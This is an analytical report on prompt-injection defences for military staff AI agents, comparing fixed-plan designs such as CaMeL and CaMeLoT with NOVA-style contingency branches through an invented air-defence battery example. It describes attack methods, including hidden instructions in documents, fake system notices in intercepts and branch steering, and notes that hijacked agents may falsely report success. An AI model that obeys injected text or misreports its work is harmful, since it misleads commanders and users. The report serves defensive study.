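# Fixed plans or replanning in military AI agents built to resist prompt injection

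## Agent plans, hostile text and military staff work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software, for example to search files, read messages, fill in forms or send requests. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. One type of defence makes the agent write its plan from the user's request alone, before it reads anything an outsider could have written or altered, and then holds it to that plan so that injected text cannot add a step.

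The fixed-plan defence suits military staff work badly. A commander's staff, the officers and analysts who gather information and turn decisions into orders, often changes course because of what it has just read. Much of that reading comes from the enemy or from sources the enemy can influence. Fixing an agent's plan stops the enemy's instructions from changing it, but also stops the agent from adjusting the plan to news about the enemy. Letting any text change the plan allows both. Proposals for dealing with this differ mainly on who or what may change a plan once work has begun, and on what evidence.

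### The agent loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that work on a person's behalf by repeatedly calling tools in a loop. A tool is any software the model can start, such as an email search, a database query or a web browser. A controlling program sends the model one long text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of every tool. The model writes back either a final answer or a tool call, which names a tool and gives the details it needs. The controlling program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the whole text to the model again. The loop stops when the model writes a final answer.

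A plain agent does not need a plan. The model may write one at the start, but after every result it chooses its next step from all the text so far, including whatever the tools returned. Replanning means changing the remaining steps after work has begun because of what the agent found. A plain agent can do this at every turn, even if no one intended it to.

Designers who want more control make the plan explicit and have one model, the planner, write it. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) defines a single step as *e* = (*a*, *I*, *O*), where *a* is the action (a tool call such as "read email"), *I* is the input and *O* is the output. A plan is an ordered sequence of steps (*e*₁, …, *e*ₜ) or, where the path can fork, a directed graph of them. The paper separates the plan from the policy, which is the set of rules on what the agent may do under any plan. For example,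 if the plan has the agent draft a reply to a colleague, the policy might still forbid mail to anyone outside the organisation.

### Why text in a document can work as an order

A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email through the same channel, as text. Computers had a related weakness long before language models. Attackers put machine code where a program expected data, and the processor ran it. Chip designers responded with the no-execute bit, which marks a region of memory so that the processor won't run anything stored there. Christodorescu and colleagues ask readers to imagine building on a no-execute bit that works only with some probability, which is roughly the position with language models. Developers can label a document as data and train the model to rank any instructions inside it below the user's. That helps, but the model has learned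 only a tendency to follow the label. If a check refuses 99 per cent of forbidden actions, an attacker can keep trying different wordings until one gets through.

The attacks can be crude. Air Force Times described in November 2025 how attackers put instructions in white or tiny type inside a blog post or a PDF. In one demonstration, a researcher hid commands in a Google Docs file about horses, and when a user asked OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, to analyse the file, the chatbot replied "Trust No AI". Security papers call this *indirect* prompt injection because the attacker plants instructions in text the model will process instead of addressing the model directly. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" at the time, and Xiang and colleagues still consider it a primary barrier to the safe use of agents.

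Prompt injection is harder to fix because users often want an agent to act on text it finds during a task. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent opens the page, finds that the issue depends on another one, and summarises both. The user didn't ask for the second summary, but most users would be glad of it. Tool documentation is a clearer case, because a manual is useless unless the agent changes its behaviour after reading it. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish such cases from attacks by provenance and scope, meaning where the text that triggered the change came from and how large the change was.

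Web browsers face a similar problem because nearly every page loads code from elsewhere. They manage it by checking the code's source and confining what it can do. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents can do neither reliably. An instruction's source is hard to establish once it is one sentence among thousands, and the available ways to confine its effects are mostly probabilistic.

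### Material the enemy can write or stage

From here on, "untrusted data" means anything an outsider could have written, staged or altered. An office can often discard such data, but an intelligence section can't, because its job is to read it.

An enemy who suspects that someone is listening can transmit whatever he wants overheard, and a retreating unit can leave papers or a laptop to be found. Imagery can also mislead, since a crew can park a decoy in a field, or drive a real launcher away before a satellite passes and bring it back afterwards. On social media, anyone can post a photo of a convoy taken in another month or another war. The definition of untrusted data covers both words and physical appearances because both can influence what an agent does.

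The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, describes wordless attacks, in which enemies can degrade an AI system without access to it by planting false data in the environment, like "cognitive land mines". An essay of uncertain origin on the Brazilian site Ubirata Online gives a civilian example, in which attackers put stickers on a test track to trick a Tesla into swerving into the oncoming lane. The essay also lists emails and intercepted enemy communications as carriers of malicious text.

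Intercepted enemy radio traffic is full of real orders meant for other people, so an injected instruction does not stand out to a model by its grammar. Knowing a message's source also helps less than it would in an office. An analyst may be certain that a message came from the enemy's headquarters, which makes it more valuable as evidence but gives it no authority as a source of instructions.

The published attacks are on civilian systems. The eleven cases that Christodorescu and colleagues collect involve products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude Code. Extending this evidence from poisoned web pages to poisoned intercepts therefore requires an inference, though a small one, because the model receives text in both cases.

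### Where US forces stand in late 2026

The US military has given a very large number of people access to AI agents in about a year. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial AI models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported the arrival of xAI's and OpenAI's models at the end of August. Staff can build their own agents there. ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government* describes a tool that lets people who can't program build an agent by typing what they want, for unclassified tasks such as summarizing action items and drafting award submissions.

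By July, the department's chief digital and AI officer was citing 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, an undated Defense One page that Google sponsors and that appears to be later, puts the number of agents above half a million, with 40,000 in the first week. That is a vendor's figure, and a count of agents built does not show how many are still in use or which tools they can operate. Many are probably closer to a saved request than to the loop described above.

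The more consequential programme is Agent Network, one of seven "pace-setting projects" in the AI strategy memorandum issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Department of Defense. The strategy describes the project as covering agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). The department unveiled the project on 25 June. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reported that work would start with military decision-making and predictive targeting. The department's own release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds.

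According to the same release, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That assurance matters, but it leaves open who shaped the options. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), objects that by the time a person formally authorises the use of force, the system has already framed the choice. The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* suggests how this could go wrong without any attacker. It attributes to the Department of War an account of an AI-assisted intelligence report that falsely flagged a Chinese vessel as carrying parts for nuclear weapons and nearly led to a US boarding. The outlet is weak, and the account needs better confirmation.

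In its war on Iran, the US military used AI for staff work such as synthesising intelligence, helping to prioritise targets and building strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), which expected agents to come next. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, had already used some. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, relaying an interview in DefenseScoop, lists a tool that summarised incoming State Department cables on access, basing and overflight. It also relays an earlier report that the command used agents to assess airfields after Spain blocked access, a clear case of incoming news forcing a change of plan. Agents are also taking on smaller reporting jobs. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a spot-report agent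 that its builders say cut a 20-minute task to 90 seconds.

*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reported in October on documents that show the Army seeking autonomous agents to hack adversaries. An agent inside an enemy's network would read almost entirely untrusted data.

It is hard to judge from outside how much the department worries about prompt injection. The January memorandum tells the force to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the match between what a system does and what its users intend). It also sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not in statute. Its unclassified text has no passage on prompt injection, though the Agent Network release promises rigorous testing and oversight. A commentary in War on the Rocks notes that a June 2026 national security memorandum also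 ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, so that such systems "respect the chain of command".

In the Air Force Times article, Liav Caspi, a former member of the Israeli military's cyberwarfare unit who now runs a security company, compared an injected chatbot to "a spy in your ranks." He advised assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting what the assistant can reach. Andre Slonopas, a Virginia National Guard member and former Army cyber officer, was more confident in the Army's own defensive tools. He uses Ask Sage, a product that lets users restrict which Army data a model can draw on. The two positions are compatible, since Caspi compared an attack on a restricted system to an insider locked in a room. But a staff agent can't be completely isolated, because it has to produce at least a draft.

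### Three ways information can alter work

New information does not always require a new plan, and much of the argument over fixed plans depends on how often it does. This report separates three cases, which are its own classification and not a standard one. An example is a small office task used by Xiang and colleagues, in which an agent has to summarise the latest email from Alice and draft a reply.

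- A value change fills in a blank. Alice writes that the meeting is on Thursday, so "Thursday" goes into the draft. The steps and their order stay as they were.
- A branch choice selects a path that the planner has already written. The plan includes the line "if Alice proposes a date, check the calendar; otherwise just thank her", and her email decides which half runs.
- A new step is work that nobody wrote down. Alice replies that the figures are in a shared folder the user never mentioned, and the agent cannot write a sensible answer without opening it.

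In the notation above, a value change alters only the values that pass through *I* and *O*, a branch choice picks a route through the existing graph, and a new step adds an *e* that the graph does not contain. A fixed plan, in the strict sense of one unchanging sequence, allows only value changes.

These lines are less clear than they seem, because they depend on how narrow the tools are. If the agent has a tool that runs any script it receives, the script is technically a value, and whoever controls it can make the agent do nearly anything. With a tool that only looks up a date in a calendar, a bad value produces a wrong date. So a value change can still be harmful, especially when the value is a name, an address or a set of coordinates.

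### The battery and the intercepted message

In the example used throughout, a collection manager, the staff officer who matches intelligence questions to sensors, asks an agent to confirm that an enemy air-defence battery is still at Site A, where earlier reports placed it, and to prepare the next collection request. A collection request is a request for a satellite, drone or listening post to cover a given place at a given time. The agent can search the report database, open imagery reports and intercepts, and fill in the request form. The obvious plan is to find the newest reports on Site A, read them, judge whether the battery is there, and fill in the form.

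Among the newest reports is an intercepted message. In it someone on the enemy side writes that the battery has moved to Site B.

The sentence may be a true report, passed between two enemy units unaware that anyone is listening. It may be a deception, sent to draw the sensors to Site B while the battery stays where it is. Or it may be an injected instruction, planted by an enemy who expects a language model to read the traffic and wants it to drop Site A and do something else. An injection would usually carry more than the bare sentence, perhaps a line formatted like a system notice with an order to cancel coverage of Site A. But a flat statement can have the same effect if the model treats it as a correction to its task rather than a claim to weigh.

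Deception gives any reader, human or machine, a false picture of the world, while prompt injection works only on machines, by passing for an order. An agent may be unable to tell from a message's text which of the two it contains, and a tired analyst might also struggle to.

The sentence's effect depends on the plan. If the form has a blank for the location and the plan lets reports fill it, the sentence changes a value, and Site B replaces Site A. If the planner wrote "if the battery has left, request a wide-area search; if not, request another look at Site A", the sentence determines which branch is taken. If the plan covers only Site A, acting on the sentence requires new steps, such as searching for older reporting on Site B or checking whether the road there can bear the launchers.

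An agent that ignores a true report sends the next sensor pass over an empty field, and the staff loses track of a weapon that can shoot down its aircraft. Believing a false report is also dangerous, because the agent then moves the sensor off the battery when the enemy wants it moved. Vendors are already proposing designs with no person between the cue and the sensor. *Securing America’s Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), written for the company Scale AI, describes alerting agents in which a low-quality sensor that detects an anomaly instantly tasks a better one to investigate. Anyone who can fake the anomaly can then influence where the better sensor looks.

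A careful human analyst would probably ask for coverage of both sites, or look for a second source on Site B before working on the form. The obvious plan includes neither step.

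## Fixing the whole plan before anything untrusted is read

The designers of fixed-plan agents would accept that their agent can miss a step a careful analyst would have taken, because they think letting it replan after reading untrusted data is worse. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) judge that a general-purpose agent built on today's large language models (LLMs) is unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees. They expect better training and attack detectors to help but not to solve the problem. So they ask which useful agents people can build now, given that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted data, that data must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

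The poor record of softer defences is an argument for fixing the plan first. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). A fixed plan doesn't depend on the model spotting an attack, because the planner finishes its work before any hostile text arrives.

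### From two models to a program

The idea goes back to Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the agent's work between two models. The planner takes the user's requests and can use tools. The reader processes untrusted data and has no tools. A controller made of ordinary software passes work between them.

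Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The planner tells the controller to fetch it, and the controller stores the text as $VAR1. The planner then asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email text to the reader, stores the reader's summary as $VAR2 and tells the planner only that the job is done. The planner then has the controller display $VAR2 to the user. The planner sees only the variable names, never the email or the summary. Willison allowed the reader's answer to go to the planner only if ordinary software can verify it, for instance when it must be one category from a fixed list.

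This kept untrusted text away from the planner, but Willison's planner still picked its actions one at a time, as an ordinary agent does, instead of fixing the plan in advance. He called his solution "pretty bad", mainly because it was complicated to build and unpleasant to use. One programming mistake that let untrusted text through to the planner would undo all the protection.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a pattern called plan-then-execute, in which the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. In their example, the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe" produces two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that writes an email to John Doe's address with the body left blank. Someone who plants instructions in a calendar entry can change what the email says, but can't change who receives it or add a third call.

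A list like this restrains the model only if the surrounding software enforces it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving the agent only the tool it needs at each step. For example, while adding up a total, it should have a calculator but no way to send mail.

The list can also be written as a short program that calls tools and passes untrusted text to reader models. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this code-then-execute and treat it as the most extreme form of the two-model pattern.

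### How CaMeL runs a task

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning), which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it as the first credible defence he had seen that did not rely solely on adding more AI.

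It also fixes a flaw in his own design. In the DeepMind researchers' example, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The reader extracts the address from the notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the reader return the attacker's address instead. The two-model agent then takes all the right steps but sends the document to the wrong person.

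In CaMeL, the planner receives the user's request but never the contents of an email, a file or a web page. It turns the request into a program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. An interpreter, also ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs a fact from a document, it calls the reader as a function and specifies the form of the answer, such as an email address. The answer goes into a variable whose value the planner never receives.

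The interpreter also attaches a label to every value. The label records where the value came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which builds on CaMeL's code. A value taken from another value inherits its label. If Bob's address came from notes that outsiders can write in, the address counts as untrusted too.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that receives the call, its inputs and their labels. The policy either allows the call or denies it with a reason. For example, the policy for changing a password allows the change only if the new password came from a trusted source, and otherwise returns the message "The password does not come from the user." An email policy might allow messages to known contacts and ask the user about anyone else. So in Bob's case, the attacker can still plant his own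 address, but the program can't send anything to it until the user agrees.

### What the design guarantees

Fixing the plan first guarantees control-flow integrity, meaning that only the steps the planner wrote can run, in the order and under the conditions it wrote. Dongol's formal model of the two-model pattern covers the worst case, in which the attacker chooses the reader's answers. Even then, an injection can only corrupt an answer, because the reader has no tools and the planner has already finished.

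The guarantee depends on the software around the models. Dongol's proofs rest on seven assumptions, several of which would need attention in a headquarters. A trusted interpreter has to run the plan, so that no model can skip or alter a step. Every tool call and every untrusted read has to pass through the software that enforces the rules. Models must not carry anything from hostile text into a fresh session. The attacker must be unable to write to any source that the system treats as trusted, which rules out even a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders. Dongol doesn't discuss military systems, but the same reasoning suggests that a report database is untrusted if its reports quote enemy messages, even if friendly analysts maintain it.

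The values can be false despite the guarantee. The reader may have misread the text or followed instructions in it, or the text itself may be a lie, and the label shows only where the answer came from. The damage a false value can do depends on the tool that receives it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant whose plan commits to two harmless-looking commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and copy them to a public network drive.

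Secrets need separate protection. In Dongol's model, the corrupted answer may depend on everything the program passed to the reader. If a program gives the reader an enemy message and a friendly unit's position, the answer can contain that position, and the program may then put it somewhere the enemy can see. Dongol also points out that a monitor that denied every call would satisfy his security criterion, so builders have to check separately that the system still gets work done.

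### The battery as a program

Suppose the collection manager from the earlier example makes his request to an agent of this type. The planner might write the following, with invented tool names:

```
reports  = search_reports(place="Site A", newest=5)
position = reader("Latest reported position of the battery?",
                  reports, answer=GRID_REFERENCE)
grounds  = reader("Summarise the evidence in two sentences",
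                  reports, answer=TEXT)
fill_request(target="air-defence battery", place=position,
             sensor="imaging satellite", reason=grounds)
```

The search returns five reports, including the intercepted message that places the battery at Site B. The reader returns a grid reference for Site B. The interpreter labels the reference as coming from the reports, and the form goes forward with Site B in it. The new location passes through the fixed plan as a value without changing any step, and it would also do so if the message were a deception.

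Suppose the message also contains a line, formatted as a system notice, that orders all coverage of Site A cancelled. The reader may well obey it, but the program can't carry out the order, because its second line accepts only a grid reference and no line cancels anything. The enemy may still get much of what he wanted, because if the staff has only one satellite pass, a request that names Site B leaves Site A unwatched.

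If an honest report included a forecast of cloud over Site B all week, an analyst would request a different sensor, perhaps a listening post. The program can't, because the planner wrote "imaging satellite" into the last line, where the reader's answers can't change it, and no other line sends a request. The planner could have let the reader choose the sensor, but then the enemy could have influenced that choice too. With a fixed plan, the planner has to decide, before it knows what outsiders have written, which parts of the work they may influence.

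The free-text field is the weakest point in the program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a reader's draft can carry instructions, or further injections, to the user's coworkers. If another agent processes collection requests, it receives the enemy's sentence in a form from its own side's staff.

CaMeL's policies are also harder to write for this task than for email. An office can keep a list of known contacts, and a message to anyone else is unusual enough to justify asking the user. Almost all information about an enemy battery's location comes from material the enemy could have influenced, so requiring a trusted source would block nearly every request, while accepting intercepts would block very few. This is an inference from the civilian designs. Civilian tasks can have the same problem. Xiang and colleagues note that CaMeL's rule for payments requires the recipient to come from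 the user's own words. If a user writes "Please pay the bill from xyz@abc.com" and the payee's details are on the invoice, the rule blocks an ordinary payment.

### Two tasks that break a fixed plan

The main objection to fixed plans is that ordinary work goes wrong in ways nobody foresaw. Xiang and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip company NVIDIA, give two cases in which this happens without an attacker.

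In one example, a user asks an agent to pull last week's sales from the company's billing system and plot the trend. The planner writes a call to the web address it has for invoices. When the call runs, the server replies that this address, or endpoint, is permanently gone, because the company has replaced it with a new one. A useful agent would look up the current documentation, switch to the new endpoint and adjust the code that reads the results. An agent that can't revise its plan may repeat the same failing call and never finish.

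The other case is debugging, where a user asks a coding agent to run a set of tests and fix whatever fails. The steps are to run the tests, read the failure log and change the code, but the log determines what the change should be. One failure may come from a simple counting error, while another may come from two processes interfering with each other and need a much larger repair. Each repair also changes what fails next, so the agent has to run the tests again, often several times.

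A planner with up-to-date documentation would have avoided the retired endpoint, but in debugging, finding out what to do next is the task itself, so no amount of preparation removes the need for it. Xiang and colleagues reject writing branches for such events in advance, partly because nobody can list them all and partly because an attacker may be able to influence which branch runs.

Intelligence work probably contains both types, though this is an inference. A sensor that has gone off station resembles the retired endpoint. An analyst who learns that the battery has moved may then ask which road it took and whether the bridge on that road can carry it, which is more like debugging a program.

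Beurer-Kellner and colleagues partly concede this. They think a fixed plan limits an email assistant very little, because the choice and order of its actions should hardly ever depend on what a stranger wrote. Even "Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week" is manageable if the plan can cover a list of recipients that the planner doesn't yet know. They are less hopeful about an assistant that answers questions from a database. Such an agent normally looks at its first results and decides whether it needs another query. With a fixed plan, it can still run one query and chart the result, but it can't judge whether the data answer the question.

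### Failing where someone can see it

A defender of fixed plans can reply that a blocked task fails visibly, so the agent can hand it back. The CaMeL paper may not make this argument, but it follows from how the system works. A policy denial includes a reason, and the server returns an error when an endpoint has gone. Someone can read either message, add what is missing to the request ("use the new billing address") and start again with a fresh plan, which the planner writes without seeing any hostile text. A hijacked agent may give no such sign, and may report success. Headquarters staff are better off knowing that a collection request was not sent than being unaware that the enemy has redirected it.

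I find this convincing for denied calls and broken tools, provided someone reads the message in time.

A satellite pass can end before the collection manager returns from a briefing. People who handle many such messages also get careless. The CaMeL paper, as Willison quotes it, lists user fatigue among the unsolved problems, along with the work of writing and maintaining the policies.

The reply is weaker when a program finishes without an error but answers the wrong question. Suppose the planner had written Site A into the last line of the battery program and used the reader only for the summary. The agent would have read that the battery had left, put that in the "reason" field and requested another look at Site A, now empty. The database assistant that can't tell whether its data are sufficient has the same weakness.

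Nikolaou and colleagues found many failures that no security rule caught. They ran 97 ordinary office tasks, without attacks, through CaMeL and their extension of it, with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the planner. In 22 tasks both systems permitted the plan but it did not do what the user wanted, and in 17 both blocked it. Their count does not separate plans that crashed from plans that finished with a wrong result, and they expect a stronger planner to do better. Still, passing a security check is weak evidence that a plan suits the task.

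### Checking the plan before it runs

The extension, CaMeLoT, comes from a team based partly at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. It addresses a practical drawback of CaMeL, which checks each call only when the program reaches it. The team's example is an agent in a security operations centre, the office that watches an organisation's networks for intrusions. Nobody there may disconnect a computer from the network without approval from the incident response team. If the plan left out the request for approval, CaMeL would let the agent complete a long analysis and stop it only at the last step.

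CaMeLoT reads the program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach and every move between points, and marks each point with the tool in use and the origin of its inputs. A model checker, which is software that searches such a map exhaustively, then tests it against rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen before or after what. The rule on approval takes this form:

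AG(isolate_host ⇒ approval_requested)

AG means "at every point on every possible path", so the formula requires that whenever the program isolates a computer, it has already requested approval. If the program can break this rule, the checker returns a counterexample, a specific path that breaks it. CaMeLoT describes the path in plain language, prompts the planner to repair the program, and repeats the check until the program passes or reaches the repair limit. This happens before the agent reads anything untrusted, so an attacker's text can't influence the repairs.

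The team tested this on seven security-centre rules, writing one unsafe plan to break each. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The team had picked rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the result illustrates the difference between the systems but doesn't measure how often it matters. In a second test, the planner wrote the plans itself from requests meant to produce bad ones. In one request, a user says that time is short and tells the agent to skip the approval. CaMeLoT caught all four bad plans and CaMeL caught none. This result may be more useful for staff work, because a hurried officer can ask for a bad plan even when there is no enemy attack.

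CaMeLoT checks a plan before the program runs, when the actual values and who can read a given file are still unknown. It therefore treats any doubtful value as untrusted and sometimes blocks a safe plan. CaMeL does the remaining checks at run time.

In the battery case, the method could add one of the steps missing from the obvious plan. A headquarters could require the program to search for a second source before making any collection request based on an intercept. The checker would then reject the four-statement program above, and the planner would add the search before the agent opened any reports. The rule can't ensure that the second source is honest. It also can't account for cloud over Site B or a retired endpoint, because Nikolaou and colleagues treat each tool as a black box and examine only the program that calls it.

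## Writing the contingencies into the plan in advance

Cloud over a target is a predictable problem when planning satellite passes. Before opening any reports, the planner could have written that a cloudy forecast means asking for a listening post instead, and the battery program would have worked. Retired web addresses are nearly as predictable, since companies often replace them. Advocates of contingency plans (fixed plans that also contain branches for situations the planner foresees) think most adaptation is like this, and that much of what looks like replanning is a choice between options that someone could have listed the day before.

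A contingency plan keeps control-flow integrity because the planner writes the branches before any hostile text arrives. An attacker who controls what the reader sees can't add a branch but may still influence which one runs, which is known as branch steering.

### How NOVA picks a branch

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed attempt, working on computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by looking at the screen and then clicking or typing. They argue that screens are more predictable than they look, so a planner that never sees the screen can still list the few states the computer is likely to be in at each point of a task. Fixed plans seem unsuited to these agents because they normally look again before every click, and the same click can log in, delete data or open an advertisement, depending on what is under the pointer.

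Their method, NOVA (Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action), runs on top of CaMeL. The planner writes the whole program at the start, and the program repeats the same sequence for each part of the task:

1. Observe. The program asks the reader, here a model that interprets images as well as text, to describe the screen or list the buttons on it.
2. Verify. The planner has already written down a guess, for example that a cookie banner (a pop-up asking visitors to accept tracking) is visible. A function named `verify_hypothesis` passes the guess and the reader's description to a model whose only job is to compare the two, and returns yes or no.
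3. Act. The interpreter takes the branch that the planner wrote for that answer. After a click, the program checks whether the screen changed, and tries a fallback if it didn't.

The planner writes the question and specifies what the program does for each answer, but it never receives the answer. The working code also allows a third answer, UNKNOWN, which the planner must provide for in advance.

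One test task is "Browse the natural products database". It starts with a browser open on drugs.com, a medicines website, but the request doesn't mention this. GPT-5's plan therefore checks for three possible starting states, each with its own branch: a website is open, the desktop is showing, or the browser is on an empty search page. If none of them holds, a fourth branch tries the browser's address bar anyway. To handle cookie banners, the plan includes four descriptions of the "accept" button and two ways of looking for each, one that uses a picture of the screen and one that searches the list of elements behind the page. At the end, the plan checks whether a natural products database is on the screen and records success or failure.

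Foerster and colleagues also show a weaker plan for the same task, written by Gemini 3 Pro. After typing a search, that program sets the variable for "we are on the results page" to OK without checking the screen. If the search box did not register the typing, every later step relies on a false assumption. The researchers judge that the plan has too few branches and is overconfident.

### Forty branches, half of them idle

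The team counted what 886 NOVA plans contained and compared them with 242 plans that CaMeL produced for AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks such as sending messages, booking travel and making payments. They also ran desktop tasks without `verify_hypothesis` and without NOVA's planning advice.

| Average per plan | Office tasks | Desktop tasks without NOVA | Desktop tasks with NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
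| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a model's reading | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

The office plans are hardly contingency plans. In 79 per cent of their branches, the condition depends only on values inside the program, such as a loop counter, and not on what the agent found. In NOVA plans the figure is 9 per cent.

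Roughly half the steps in a NOVA plan don't run on any given occasion, because they are fallbacks for states that didn't arise. NOVA plans have nearly one branch per tool call, so a failed step usually has a fallback the agent can use to recover. Without NOVA, one missed click spoiled the steps after it, and the agent managed only short, self-contained jobs such as changing a font size.

Writing the contingencies in advance costs money before the agent's first click. On a 17-task sample, the planner accounted for $3.90 of a $5.40 bill, which excludes the main screen-reading model that the team ran on its own machines.

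### Branches in a headquarters

Military staffs have long written contingencies into their plans. A branch is an option within the main plan for changing course if a foreseen event occurs. A sequel is a follow-on operation that the staff prepares for one of the ways the current operation could end. Staffs identify many of them in the war game, in which officers play their own course of action against the enemy's likely moves. The Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web* lists branches and sequels first among the results of that step.

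A plan may branch at a decision point. The standard definition, which *Engineer* (2014), an Army professional magazine, quotes from the Army publication ADP 5-0, is a point in space or time at which the commander or staff "anticipates making a key decision concerning a specific course of action". This definition predates the Army's separate field manual on planning, *Planning and Orders Production* (2022).

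The staff ties decision points to named areas of interest so that someone notices when a decision is due. The staff watches these places because activity there would support or rule out a guess about the enemy. The decision support template puts this information on a map. Marine Corps University's *5-29 Decision Spt Tools* describes it as showing decision points, named areas of interest, areas for engaging targets, and time phase lines, which mark how far forces should have moved by a given time.

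The template comes with a table called the decision support matrix. For each decision point, the table lists the location, the criteria, the possible actions, the unit that would act, and the unit that has to observe and report. It also accounts for time, because some options may be gone once the enemy has passed a decision point.

The matrix maps closely onto a NOVA program. A report from a named area of interest corresponds to the observation, the criterion to the guess, and the listed action to the branch. In the battery example, Sites A and B would be named areas of interest, "launchers seen at Site B" would be a criterion, and moving the next satellite pass would be the action. Fire planners similarly prepare on-call targets in advance and engage them only on request.

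Decision points "do not dictate commander's decisions", Byerly writes in *Flattening the Decision Cycle in Tactical Units*; they show only that a decision is required, and when. A commander who learns something the matrix doesn't mention can set it aside, so a staff can get by with a less detailed matrix. NOVA's interpreter takes the branch as soon as the answer arrives, with no officer to fill the gaps, so the planner must write down every option the agent will have.

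Staffs also miss branches. The Company Leader's *Commander's Decisions* (2020) advises commanders to name their likely decisions in their first planning guidance instead of waiting for them to emerge from the war game, because decisions nobody considers early may be skipped.

### The arithmetic of coverage

If a plan depends on *k* yes-or-no observations, and each can go either way whatever the others show, there are 2ᵏ possible combinations. Three observations give 8 combinations, ten give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million. If every combination needed its own response, the planner would have to write a tree with 2ᵏ endings and 2ᵏ − 1 tests, or 1,023 tests for ten observations. Foerster and colleagues accept that the number of branches grows exponentially, and add that a vague request makes this worse because the planner must allow for more starting states.

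An average NOVA plan has 24 branches that depend on a model's reading of the screen. If those branches were independent, they would allow nearly 17 million combinations, far too many for 213 lines of code to handle separately.

Most combinations don't need their own branch. A cookie banner calls for the same response on any website, so the program handles it and then returns to the path it would have followed without the banner. Ten such tests in sequence need only ten short responses to cover all 1,024 combinations. Some observations also exclude each other. A computer that is showing its desktop is not showing a website, so GPT-5's three guesses about the starting screen lead to three branches and a fallback instead of eight branches.

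The tree of contingencies grows only where the right response to one observation depends on the others. Suppose the battery has moved, cloud covers the new site, and the only listening post in range is busy with another task. Each problem has a routine response by itself, but together they may call for something else, perhaps a drone or a request to the other task's owner.

Foerster and colleagues write common routines for accepting cookies, checking whether a browser is open and recovering from a failed click once in the planner's standing instructions, so that the planner can concentrate on what is specific to the task. Military staffs use standing procedures in the same way. A unit's drill for losing radio contact is written once and applies under every branch of the plan. Staffs also limit their plans to what matters most, preparing for a handful of enemy courses of action and for the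 decisions that only the commander can make.

Even after pruning, people struggle with the number of branches. RallyPoint's *The British Way of War*, a repost of an argument about the British Army, objects that decision-point tactics at divisional level need many contingency and branch plans for each decision. It argues that the headquarters can't process them all and the battle groups below can't understand them.

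A language model has much less trouble writing forty branches, which is an advantage. Foerster and colleagues say one benefit of their design is that a person can inspect and approve the plan before it runs. But an officer who has to approve 213 lines with forty forks, half of which will never run, will probably skim them.

### The battery with three branches

Suppose the collection manager tells the agent that Site B is the battery's known alternate site and that both sites lie in Sector 4. A NOVA-style planner might write this, with invented tool names and with the target and reason fields left out:

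```
reports = search_reports(subject="air-defence battery", newest=5)
finding = reader("Where do these reports place the battery?",
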